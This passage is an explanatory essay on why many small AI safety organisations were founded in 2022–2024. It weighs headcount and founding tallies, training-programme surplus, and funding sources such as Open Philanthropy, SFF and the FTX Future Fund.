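# The wave of new AI safety organisations in the 2020s: why so many small groups were founded and what became of them

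## What was founded, when, and how it is counted

AI safety is the field that works to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Its technical researchers test what AI models can do, try to train them to behave as their developers intend, or study what goes on inside them, which is called interpretability. Other people in the field write policy, campaign, forecast or draft standards. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety and supporting those already there, through courses, fellowships and shared offices.

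Before 2020, a small number of institutes and companies did most AI safety work. Between 2022 and 2024, founders set up dozens of new organisations, most with a handful of staff. Many were narrow groups, meaning small organisations devoted to one research programme, method, audience or service. People in the field give three explanations for the wave: training programmes produced more people than existing employers could hire, philanthropists had money to give, and new problems, such as testing large language models for dangerous abilities, required specialists. They disagree about whether starting so many groups was wise. Judging these claims requires knowing how many groups there were and when they began. The most detailed public source for this is a pair of tables that one person built.

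### The field before the wave

*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the first dedicated organisation to July 2000. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a "friendly" self-improving AI. It later turned to reducing the danger of an unfriendly AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley followed in the next decade. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, opened with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder.

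Several of these bodies had a university behind them, and most had a broad remit. The typical newcomer of 2022 to 2024 was much smaller. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time employees count as one. It dates 39 technical entries to those three years, and 24 of them have five FTEs or fewer. Five of the 39 account for 159 of the 341 FTEs: the British government's AI Security Institute, the model-testing groups METR and Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Apart Research, which runs short research sprints.

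Budgets are harder to determine than staff numbers, and they vary widely. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) gives a few guesses based on public information. The Buddhism & AI Initiative has four members and probably a six-figure dollar sum in seed funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group founded by a former congressman, has 34 employees and probably spends over $20 million a year. Most small groups are charities, and some are companies. A project that is not a legal entity can use fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity holds its money and handles its administration. The usual funders are Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn.

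### McAleese's count

McAleese published his figures in September 2025. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles what it finds, then used the organisations' websites to estimate how many people worked at each. Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS, also gave him data. McAleese sorted the results into a technical table of 70 entries with 645 full-time-equivalent staff and a non-technical table of 45 entries with 489.

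He later revised both totals. After a reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice in the technical table, he corrected the technical total to 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active in 2025. The rows of the corrected table add up to 629, but there are now 69 of them and the text still gives the number as 70. He revised the non-technical total to 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the table below the text still has the original 45 rows.

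McAleese used the tables to plot the number of active organisations and their staff for each year from 2010 to 2025, then fitted curves to the points. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with organisations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%. At these rates, the number of organisations doubles about every 3.2 years and their staff about every 3.6. One reader thought the last points looked more like an S-curve, with growth levelling off. McAleese replied that three months of 2025 remained and that his table could not yet include every organisation founded that year.

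The headcount curve is less reliable than the organisation curve. McAleese recorded only each organisation's current staff figure and applied it to every year since its founding, as he explained to a reader who found the early totals too high. Google DeepMind, an AI company founded in 2010, is therefore counted as having 30 safety FTEs that year. A group that grew from two people to thirty shows no growth after its first year. The 21% therefore largely reflects when organisations were founded, weighted by their size in 2025.

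McAleese's estimates for two separate years avoid this problem. He put the whole field at about 400 FTEs in 2022 (300 technical and 100 non-technical) and about 1,100 in 2025 (roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical). The doubling in technical FTEs is plausible and equals growth of about 26% a year. His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted.

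The fivefold rise on the non-technical side is much less reliable. Organisations that existed before 2022 account for 253 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, but McAleese's estimate for the entire non-technical field in 2022 was 100. Either those older organisations more than doubled their safety staff in three years or, more likely, he counted more broadly the second time. The 2025 table includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work on many questions about AI and society, and it lists 50 FTEs for the European Commission's AI Office. McAleese also reports that a straight line fits the non-technical data well, yet he gives the growth as about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling, and the 30% must be some kind of average.

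### Foundings by year

Founding dates show the wave more directly than headcounts do. The figures below are tallies of the rows in McAleese's tables, with Apart Research counted once. He did not publish these tallies himself.

| Year | Technical entries | Non-technical entries | Separate new organisations, both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 11 |
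| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 22 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The last column is closer to what people mean by new AI safety organisations. It leaves out professors' research groups, individual researchers, government bodies and a safety team inside Meta. It also leaves out MIRI, which was not new. McAleese recorded it as closing on the technical side and starting on the non-technical side in 2024 because it had moved from research to advocacy. Epoch AI (a forecasting institute) and the Center for AI Safety appear in both tables but count only once each. That leaves 47 organisations for 2022 to 2024. The number could change by a few either way, since it includes a Harvard student team and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and someone could reasonably exclude either.

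Technical foundings rose earlier than non-technical ones. McAleese's data imply that the number of active technical organisations grew by 56% in both 2021 and 2022, then by about a quarter in each of the next two years. His fitted growth rate of 24% hides this early burst. Most of the burst came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so public excitement about ChatGPT cannot have started it. Non-technical foundings stayed at two a year through 2021 and rose only afterwards, mostly in 2023 and 2024, when governments were setting up their own AI safety institutes.

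The technical entrants' areas of work also changed. McAleese classed two of the fourteen entrants in 2022 as interpretability groups, both at universities. In 2024 he classed six of the fifteen that way, including Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex. AI security, the protection of AI systems against attack and misuse, had no entrants in 2022, one in 2023 and three in 2024.

A list compiled in 2025 will tend to exaggerate a rise in new organisations, because its compiler is least likely to find groups that started early and closed quickly. There is some evidence for the rise that does not depend on lists of founding dates. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes Zvi Mowshowitz's three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helping to decide who received grants. He struggled to find applications worth funding in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even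 more in 2025, many from groups whose needs were outgrowing what the fund could pay. His sample covers only groups that applied to one fund or that he added himself, and applications can improve without the number of organisations growing.

### What the tables leave out

The entries in the technical table vary widely. They include METR, with 31 FTEs; Stephen Byrnes, a single researcher; and the British research agency ARIA, listed with one FTE. Six of the 39 technical entries from 2022 to 2024 are individual professors' research groups, for which the founding date may be little more than the year the professor took up a post or turned to the subject.

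Some dates for proper organisations are doubtful too. McAleese dates OpenAI to 2016, while the *Timeline of AI safety* dates it to 2015. He dates Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, to 2021. The *Timeline* gives 2019 as its likely start and 2021 as the year it likely grew to a noticeable size. Errors of a year or two hardly affect a curve that starts in 2010, but they matter more when comparing single years with ten or fifteen foundings each. A few wrong dates could easily produce the dip to ten technical entries in 2023.

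A researcher at CHAI raised the broadest objection in the comments under McAleese's post. He argued that the tables count only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, far fewer than the number who do AI safety work. Many academics study the same problems under other labels. He also said that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese estimated, and that the tables omitted Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and suggested adding an "other" category.

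A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge made the opposite complaint, that McAleese had overcounted. He had listed the centre with 25 FTEs, but the staff member estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes. McAleese said that he had guessed what share of each such institute worked on safety and might have guessed too high. Another reader asked why Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations were missing. McAleese had never come across them.

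The large AI companies are probably the biggest gap in the headcount. McAleese gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a total of 105 FTEs, 85 technical and 20 in governance. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a far higher figure from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI. For Anthropic alone, McAleese's estimate is 40 and Glass.ai's is 119. Part of the difference comes from Glass.ai's wide definition, which included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. But all three companies that McAleese counted told Mint that Glass.ai's estimate was too low, and none would supply its own number. The total of 1,100 could therefore easily be a few hundred too low. The count of foundings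 by year barely changes, since all three companies predate the wave.

The situation in China is similar. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes technical safety research there as growing, while independent organisations have almost no money. Chinese law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a graduate who worries about AI risk has few places to work on it full-time. A better search of Chinese sources would therefore add many researchers to McAleese's headcount, mostly in universities and companies, but few independent groups to the list of foundings.

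### The MATS map of 2026

In the spring of 2026 MATS paid for a more ambitious count. An independent contractor spent several weeks trying to find every AI safety organisation, whether it did research, policy or training, and to establish its headcount and annual spending. MATS owns the data, and the contractor expected MATS to publish the totals in a formal report later that year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* contain personal observations but no totals.

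The map will not be entirely independent of McAleese's tables. Kidd, who supplied data to McAleese, is chief executive of MATS and co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Both organisations are listed in the technical table. He has an interest in the field looking large and healthy, though nothing suggests that he distorted any figure.

The contractor who compiled the map commented mostly on why staff are hard to count. Someone who holds posts at several organisations can be counted more than once. One man was listed in senior roles at four of them because he had funded many safety groups and then joined their leadership or advised them. Contractors, including the compiler, were missing from the count because organisations don't list them on their staff pages.

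Money is just as easy to count twice. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages expenses for 26 research groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, so the same dollar can appear in both its accounts and those of the group that spends it. It also supports work on risks unrelated to AI. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk. The compiler found it odd to count a fifth of it as an AI safety organisation, and such cases are likely to become more common as general-purpose charities take up the subject.

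It is also hard to decide whether a project counts as an organisation. The compiler found many websites that someone had evidently built in a burst of enthusiasm, with a statement of the problem, a call to action and a contact address, but no activity since. From outside, a quiet group looks the same as an abandoned one. The compiler chose one site as an example of an abandoned project, then heard that its founders might be working out of public view. Sources can disagree even about well-documented bodies. McAleese gives the China AI Safety and Development Association ten full-time-equivalent staff, while the compiler describes it as a network of existing institutions with no staff and almost no budget.

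## The view that trained people outnumbered the jobs

If training programmes produced capable researchers faster than existing organisations hired them, some of those without jobs had good reason to found their own organisations. Their alternatives were to work alone on a short grant or leave the field.

Marius Hobbhahn gave the fullest version of this argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Four months earlier he had launched Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every available place. The low end was for people who could do useful work within a month of starting a job, and the high end was for people who could do so within half a year with good mentoring.

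He admitted that he had no solid method and hoped that somebody would make a proper estimate. He based his guess on what he had seen. Apollo was hiring, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He knew of capable people whom MATS, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had turned away, and of others who had failed to get into MLAB and REMIX, two courses run by Redwood Research. Some MATS graduates couldn't find full-time work, and experienced engineers at ordinary technology companies couldn't find a way into AI safety. People hiring elsewhere told him that they rejected good candidates for lack of money or mentors. He kept the exact numbers private.

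These observations overlap, because the same person can apply to MATS, Redwood and Anthropic in one year and be rejected by all three. An impression formed from all three sets of rejections will therefore exaggerate the surplus. Hobbhahn also disclosed that he had a stake in the answer, since he had just started an organisation and naturally believed there had been a gap for it to fill.

He had also been a job seeker himself, and described his search in the late summer of 2022 in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). He was doing a PhD in machine learning and had assumed that a job would be easy to find. He picked out five or six organisations, reached the final stages at several and got no offer. He thought that each time the organisation had chosen the better candidate. A year later, after perhaps 70 to 100 interviews as an employer, he reported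 far more good applicants than positions, but he also pointed out that any desirable job is hard to get. A large number of applicants shows that many people want the work, but it is weaker evidence than it seems of how many could do it.

The replies to his September post gave mixed evidence. A data scientist who had led a team described a year and a half of rejections from safety groups, but later added that the post had led to a good position. Another reader asked why some of the jobs paid so much if the pool of candidates was so large. The likely reason is that most of the surplus candidates were junior. When Timaeus, a new interpretability group, launched that October, its founders wrote that the field was still short of senior researchers and mentors. Employers can turn away dozens of promising beginners and still have to pay well for the few people who could supervise them.

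### Why existing organisations did not hire them

Even if capable people were available, existing organisations could not easily take on more of them, according to Magdalena Wache, who commented under Hobbhahn's post. She had once favoured expanding established groups because they already have management and administration in place, and more colleagues means more chances to collaborate. After talking to a few people at such groups, she decided that growth was much harder than she had assumed. Larger organisations are harder to manage and take longer to change direction because more people have to coordinate, and growing may not save much administrative work. Their projects also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can hurt the others. She saw the same difficulties in industry, where companies tend to push staff towards longer hours instead of hiring more people part-time.

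Hobbhahn's case for new groups depends on something like this surplus of trained people. Another reader questioned his claim that a new group could build a team faster than an old one, since people usually assume that percentage growth does not depend on size. If both grow by a quarter in a year, a laboratory of 40 adds ten people and a group of four adds one. New groups speed up the field's growth only if big ones grow more slowly in percentage terms, or if the new ones attract people and money that the big ones would not have got.

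There is some evidence that growth was difficult. Redwood had wanted to expand fairly quickly, but by September 2023 it had decided to shrink again. Kidd, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), wrote that grantmakers had held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. He accepted that this could be right in particular cases, but thought it generally discouraged people from building anything ambitious. He disclosed that, as a founder, he had an interest in the question.

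When Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with a team of eight, it believed it could manage more people. It wanted a few months to settle in before hiring, but the main obstacle was a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget, and it put off hiring until it could close the gap. When it advertised later that year, it aimed to make only two to four offers for the team that tests models.

Employers also had little reason to train anyone. Hobbhahn noted that companies in most industries expect to spend a new recruit's first few months teaching them. AI safety groups could choose candidates who were useful almost from the first day, so they passed over people who needed six months of guidance. Counting those people raises his estimate from 2 to 20.

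The usual fallback was independent research on a grant. Hobbhahn thought this was a temporary solution for a small number of people. Those with families or established careers were rarely willing to take the risk, and many others worked better in a team. In his experience, women were less willing than men to try it, though he had only anecdotal evidence. Grants were also hard to get. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports many individual researchers, was short of money and had a high bar for funding. One applicant waited about ten weeks and was rejected without feedback.

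### From MATS to Apollo and Timaeus

A lack of jobs is not enough to get a group started. Founders also have to find each other, and MATS helped with this. Its winter 2022–23 programme brought together 58 scholars and 17 mentors. The scholars spent six weeks online and then two months in Berkeley, where they ran study groups and gave short weekly talks. Marius Hobbhahn wrote in his profile on the MATS website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders have to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who share a research interest and are also good to work with. At MATS he could see what everyone was working on and how they were getting on before he committed to anything.

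The next step is a trial, in which Hobbhahn recommended that two to five people work together for about half a year on independent funding, then either make the arrangement permanent or disband. Cadenza Labs, an interpretability group, started in roughly this way during the same MATS programme and was still looking for money in September 2023. The founders then need a first grant large enough to support an organisation. According to the grant summary *Jessica Rumbelow*, one such seed grant led to Leap Laboratories, which planned to pay for long-term research by selling interpretability tools. MATS counts Leap Laboratories among its alumni's start-ups.

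Apollo fits the surplus explanation closely. Hobbhahn turned to independent research after he failed to find a job, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant for it in 2022. That winter he joined MATS, where Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was his mentor. By the end of May 2023 he had a team, many of whom had worked together before. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as fiscal sponsor, and Apollo planned to leave it after six to twelve months. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June, slightly more than the funding gap Apollo had announced.

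Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. Its director, Jesse Hoogland, had a master's degree in physics and had co-founded a health-technology company. He attended the same MATS programme as Hobbhahn, also under Hubinger. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* traces the group to the interest he developed there in how AI systems change as they learn. In the summer of 2023 he helped organise a conference on the theory, which about 40 people attended in person and 140 online. Timaeus's research agenda came out of that meeting.

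The founders began planning Timaeus in June. They had secured no other funding when they asked for money on Manifund, a platform that gives selected people budgets to hand out as grants. They wanted to spend six months finding out whether the agenda was viable. By the launch in October they had raised $142,000 through the platform. The four people who led the grant included Hubinger, who was by then an adviser to Timaeus, and Kidd of MATS.

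Hoogland and his colleagues founded Timaeus because they had an idea they wanted to pursue, and nothing in their accounts suggests that they did so because they couldn't find jobs. His co-founders came from an algorithmic trading firm and a doctorate in London, and the mathematician behind the agenda worked in Melbourne. Hoogland became an AI safety researcher through MATS, where he also made contacts who later backed him. Timaeus is good evidence that training programmes can produce founders, but it does little to support the view that a shortage of jobs pushed them to start organisations.

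### What happened to other graduates

Apollo and Timaeus are the examples MATS uses most in its publicity, so they don't show how often its graduates found organisations. The most widely repeated figure comes from a 2025 recruitment notice, in which MATS claimed that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups, and that 80% worked in the field.

The wording of the 10% claim varies. In a fundraising message, Kidd gave the same percentage for alumni who had "founded AI safety orgs or teams", which could include a new team inside an existing company. MATS later used "around 10%" to advertise its summer 2026 programme and left out the word "active". Neither version lists the people counted.

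Kidd gave the total as 446 alumni, and the latest cohort had 98 people, so fewer than 350 can have graduated before 2025. That makes about 35 founders at most, and fewer organisations if any of them worked together. This is still a lot compared with the 47 new organisations in McAleese's tables for 2022 to 2024, but the two counts cover different things. MATS includes security companies, and one of its examples is Theorem, which Kidd described as launching in 2025.

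In 2024, 36 MATS scholars stayed on for a four-month extension of the programme. About five months after it ended, 18 of them answered questions from MATS. One had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs and three had no work. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. In an earlier survey of 16 scholars, joining an existing safety organisation was the first or second choice of almost all of them, and the programme's staff acknowledged that there were too few positions.

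This supports the claim that jobs were scarce, but suggests that few people responded by founding an organisation. Most people without a job worked alone, went back to university or kept looking. However, only 18 of the 36 people surveyed replied, so the 17% without work were three people. The true rate could be anywhere from 8%, if everyone who did not reply had work, to 58%, if none of them did.

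A later and larger survey has similar problems. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni chose to answer questions about their careers, and an unsigned analysis of the results warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to take part. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. Yet the analysis's commentary says that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. It also gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more, while the table above it gives 83 to 100% for each cohort. Given these discrepancies, I would not rely much on the analysis's percentages.

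An independent dataset uses profiles rather than replies from alumni to track 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done one afterwards. The latter share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, another AI safety fellowship. A second fellowship could mean that the first did not lead to a job, or that some people need six months rather than three to change career. The compiler also estimated that about 30 people worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. These results rely partly on AI tools and on one person's judgement of what counts as safety work, and the compiler called them directional. The results do not include a count of founders.

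None of these sources has a comparison group, which matters most for the 10% figure. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. People admitted through such a selective process would probably be more likely than average to start an organisation even without MATS. A fair test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the 10% mostly reflects the programme's effect or its selection of applicants.

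### Programmes, foundings and money

The growth of MATS cannot explain the start of the wave, because MATS has run only since about the beginning of 2022 and technical foundings had already tripled in 2021. Kidd himself wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that training programmes had arrived late relative to need. There may still have been a surplus of trained people in 2021, since universities and technology companies also produce capable researchers, Hobbhahn among them.

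The next few years fit this view better. Apollo and Timaeus both launched within a year of the winter 2022–23 programme, and the yearly number of new organisations doubled between 2022 and 2024. Kidd's figures also suggest that the surplus of applicants was growing. He estimated that applications to MATS grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew by a factor of 1.25. If both rates held for three years, applicants per working researcher would triple. However, applications measure interest better than ability. A growing surplus should also have produced more new organisations in 2025, but McAleese's incomplete tables for that year show far fewer.

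Many of the surplus researchers may not have been suited to founding organisations. Hobbhahn thought that few people combined the technical judgement to direct research with the skills to build an organisation. Kidd argued that the sceptical, risk-averse people who worry most about AI are often unlike those who start companies, and that the field gives researchers more status than founders. In 2026 MATS added a track for founding and field-building, which it would have had little reason to do if unemployed researchers reliably became founders on their own.

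The effect of a job shortage is hard to separate from the effect of funding, because the same donors paid at every stage. Open Philanthropy gave MATS $660,000 for research in its winter 2024–25 programme. It also made two grants totalling $1,557,000 to Timaeus and a further grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo. MATS scholars who joined the 2024 extension generally needed their own grants, which came mostly from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. In a generous year, donors could therefore pay for more trainees, more of their independent research and more of the groups they went on to found. The numbers of programmes and organisations would then rise together even if a shortage of jobs played no part.

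In 2023, some teams were ready to work before they had enough funding. Cadenza had researchers and an agenda but needed money to continue, while Apollo had enough to start but not enough to hire. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants, explained part of the difficulty in a comment under Hobbhahn's post, saying that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training or career change. A donor could therefore increase the number of trained people while declining to fund the organisations those people wanted to start.

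## The view that available money explains the wave

Someone who starts an organisation usually gives up a safer job for months of fundraising with no certain income. More people can afford to try if a donor funds them early and accepts that most attempts will fail. EA Funds, which runs grantmaking funds for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity within a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, made this case when it launched a new AI fund in August 2026. Its staff argued that how much people must give up affects how many try to found something, and that whether a pilot project goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000. They expect most such grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest.

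On this view, capable founders already existed in 2022–2024, and money from a handful of wealthy donors allowed them to start. Founders could get funding with a short proposal and no track record. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives examples. In October 2023 one of its regrantors gave Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, $7,200 so that he could do five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023, and now makes interpretability tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use.

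Manifund published these examples while raising money for its next round of grants. It chose most of them by asking an AI assistant to rank its past grants by how well they had turned out, so people who took a grant and founded nothing are missing. It also calculates that its $143,000 for Timaeus has grown 53-fold, because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. That figure measures how much money the grantee later attracted, which may have little to do with how much safer it made AI. Still, the examples show that some founders started with very small sums.

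### The main funders

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which he updated in January 2025, adds up grants from the main funders' public databases. He counts work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out subjects such as privacy and fairness. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came second, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller.

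| Funder | AI safety grants, 2023 | AI safety grants, 2024 | Median AI safety grant | Average AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million | $257,000 | $1.67 million |
| SFF | $30 million | $13.2 million | $100,000 | $274,000 |
| LTFF | $4.3 million | $4 million | $25,000 | not given |

Open Philanthropy's average grant is far above its median because it made a few very large grants, some for several years. In 2021 it gave CHAI $11 million to spend over five years, and McAleese counts the whole sum in that year's total. The yearly totals are therefore a poor guide to what grantees could spend in any one year.

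The apparent collapse in SFF's giving in 2024 is probably an error. SFF's own totals, reproduced in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), are $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024, including some grants outside AI. McAleese took his 2024 figure from a total of $19.86 million, about the size of a single SFF round that year, so he seems to have missed the rest. He classed two-thirds of that total as AI safety, and the same share of $41 million would put SFF's AI safety giving at about $27 million, only slightly less than the year before. His LTFF figures fit the fund's own records better, although its public database lacks about 123 of its 823 grants.

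The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when its funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it gave $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August, compared with the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. Few of the recipients he lists were new small groups. Ought, an existing organisation, got $5 million to build a research assistant called Elicit, and a mathematician at Cornell got $1.5 million for alignment theory.

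Many people in effective altruism thought at the time that grants had become too easy to get. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* collects essays about this from the spring of 2022, including one on people who boasted online that they had pretended to care about a cause to get a grant. Yet the Future Fund seems to have accepted just 4% of applications. This low rate doesn't prove that its standards were high, because a fund known for generosity will attract many weak proposals. The LTFF accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another, which is better evidence that a first small grant was once easy to get.

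Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were less independent of each other than they appeared. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and an Open Philanthropy employee chaired the fund. Founders whom both had rejected had few other donors to try.

### What a first grant paid for

A founder began with a written proposal and a budget. The waiting time depended on the funder, and the funders Manifund lists for 2026 give some idea of the range. Manifund itself can complete a grant in days, while the LTFF's successor quotes six to eight weeks. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on proposals for training and other field-building, but finds most of its grantees through its own research. SFF closed applications for its main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. To shorten the wait, it gives about 40 people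 budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve faster grants.

Setting up a charity can take months, so many new groups began under fiscal sponsorship, as Apollo did with Rethink Priorities. The sponsor usually kept a percentage of the grant as a fee. The drawback is that the sponsor is legally responsible for the project and can refuse an expense or activity it considers too risky.

Hobbhahn suggested budgeting $100,000 to $300,000 per person per year. A group of five would then need between $500,000 and $1.5 million. At $200,000 each the budget is $1 million, and it might break down like this:

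| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Five salaries of $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions, at 30% of salaries | $150,000 |
| Sponsor's fee, at 5% of the grant | $50,000 |
| Office, computing, travel and everything else | $300,000 |

The 30% comes from McAleese, who also estimates that an employee costs about twice their gross salary. The sponsor's fee is an assumption. Costs vary a lot with the type of work. McAleese found that total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood. If the group of five spent like Redwood, $1 million would pay salaries of only about $60,000 each.

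For a group spending $1 million a year, the median LTFF grant would last nine days, the median SFF grant five weeks and the median Open Philanthropy grant three months. A typical small grant couldn't launch a group of this size. It could support one person for a few months, or perhaps two people for the half-year trial that Hobbhahn recommended, which would cost $100,000 at the bottom of his range. Founders who wanted a proper organisation needed either one of Open Philanthropy's larger grants or several funders at once. Apollo had both in 2023, when it received about $1.54 million from Open Philanthropy, $882,000 from SFF and, according to Manifund, $335,000 from three regrantors. The total of $2.75 million was about $344,000 for each of the eight people it had at launch, though some of the money was for new staff.

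The claim that founders could get funding with a short proposal and no track record is true of the trial stage at most. Hobbhahn had already done independent research and gone through MATS before anyone gave Apollo over a million dollars.

Founders with a year's money also had less than a year to prove themselves. They had to apply for renewal by the ninth month if the funder took three months to decide, or by the seventh if it took five, as SFF did in 2026. Each new group also added to the amount donors had to give every year to keep existing groups going. At $1 million a year each, the 47 organisations founded from 2022 to 2024 would have needed $47 million annually. McAleese estimates that all funders gave a total of $111 million to AI safety in 2024. The comparison is rough, because some of the 47 cost far more than $1 million and others did not depend on donations. But unless total giving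 kept rising, renewals would leave less and less for newcomers.

### The collapse of FTX

When FTX failed in November 2022, effective altruist causes lost several hundred million dollars a year in expected future funding. Some recipients also risked losing money they had already received, because bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim certain payments made before the collapse. McAleese leaves later Future Fund grants out of his total because recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy.

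It is unclear how many small groups had to repay anything. A reader commenting on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* estimated that the Future Fund awarded roughly $150–200 million across all causes, and said that the estate could have reclaimed much of it, especially any money not yet spent. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned money voluntarily, and Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several effective altruist projects, repaid some under a settlement. The commenter did not know how often the estate had made others repay. Even an unenforced claim could have been a serious problem for a new group, which had no reserves and could not be sure its grant was safe to spend.

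The surviving funders had more applicants for less money, which tends to raise the funding bar, the expected value a proposal must reach for a funder to support it. Open Philanthropy raised its bar in 2022. The shortage became obvious later elsewhere. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers had complained for years of having too few good projects to fund, and that this had reversed only in the previous month or two. That September the LTFF reported a gap of $450,000 a month for the next half-year. Part of the gap came from a change unrelated to FTX. Open Philanthropy was replacing its direct support for the LTFF with an offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, because the two wanted to be more independent of each other.

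In 2023, Open Philanthropy still had plenty of money but too few people to assess proposals, so it might not read a founder's application promptly. Cotra, its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, wrote that its AI governance and field-building teams were understaffed too. Its division for catastrophic risks was advertising 16 jobs. The shortage probably hurt new groups more than established ones, because a grantmaker can take as long to assess a $200,000 proposal from strangers as a $2 million renewal for people they know.

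### New small funders in 2023

Several new funders opened during the shortage. Lightspeed Grants planned to give away $5 million in its first round, Manifund's regrantors had about $2 million to give out, and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies, offered about $1 million for AI safety. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund to respond quickly to urgent needs. The fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, according to Manifund.

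The first three new funders together had about $8 million, a quarter of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety in half a year. Much of this money came from an existing donor, since Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF, was also the primary funder of Lightspeed's first round. Lightspeed received about 600 applications for its $5 million, or roughly $8,000 per application. The new funders replaced little of the lost money, but they gave founders such as those of Timaeus other people to ask for funding.

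The AI companies followed late in the year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $10 million fund in October, and in December OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for technical safety research. Both programmes paid for research projects and were not set up mainly to launch organisations.

### Did foundings follow the money?

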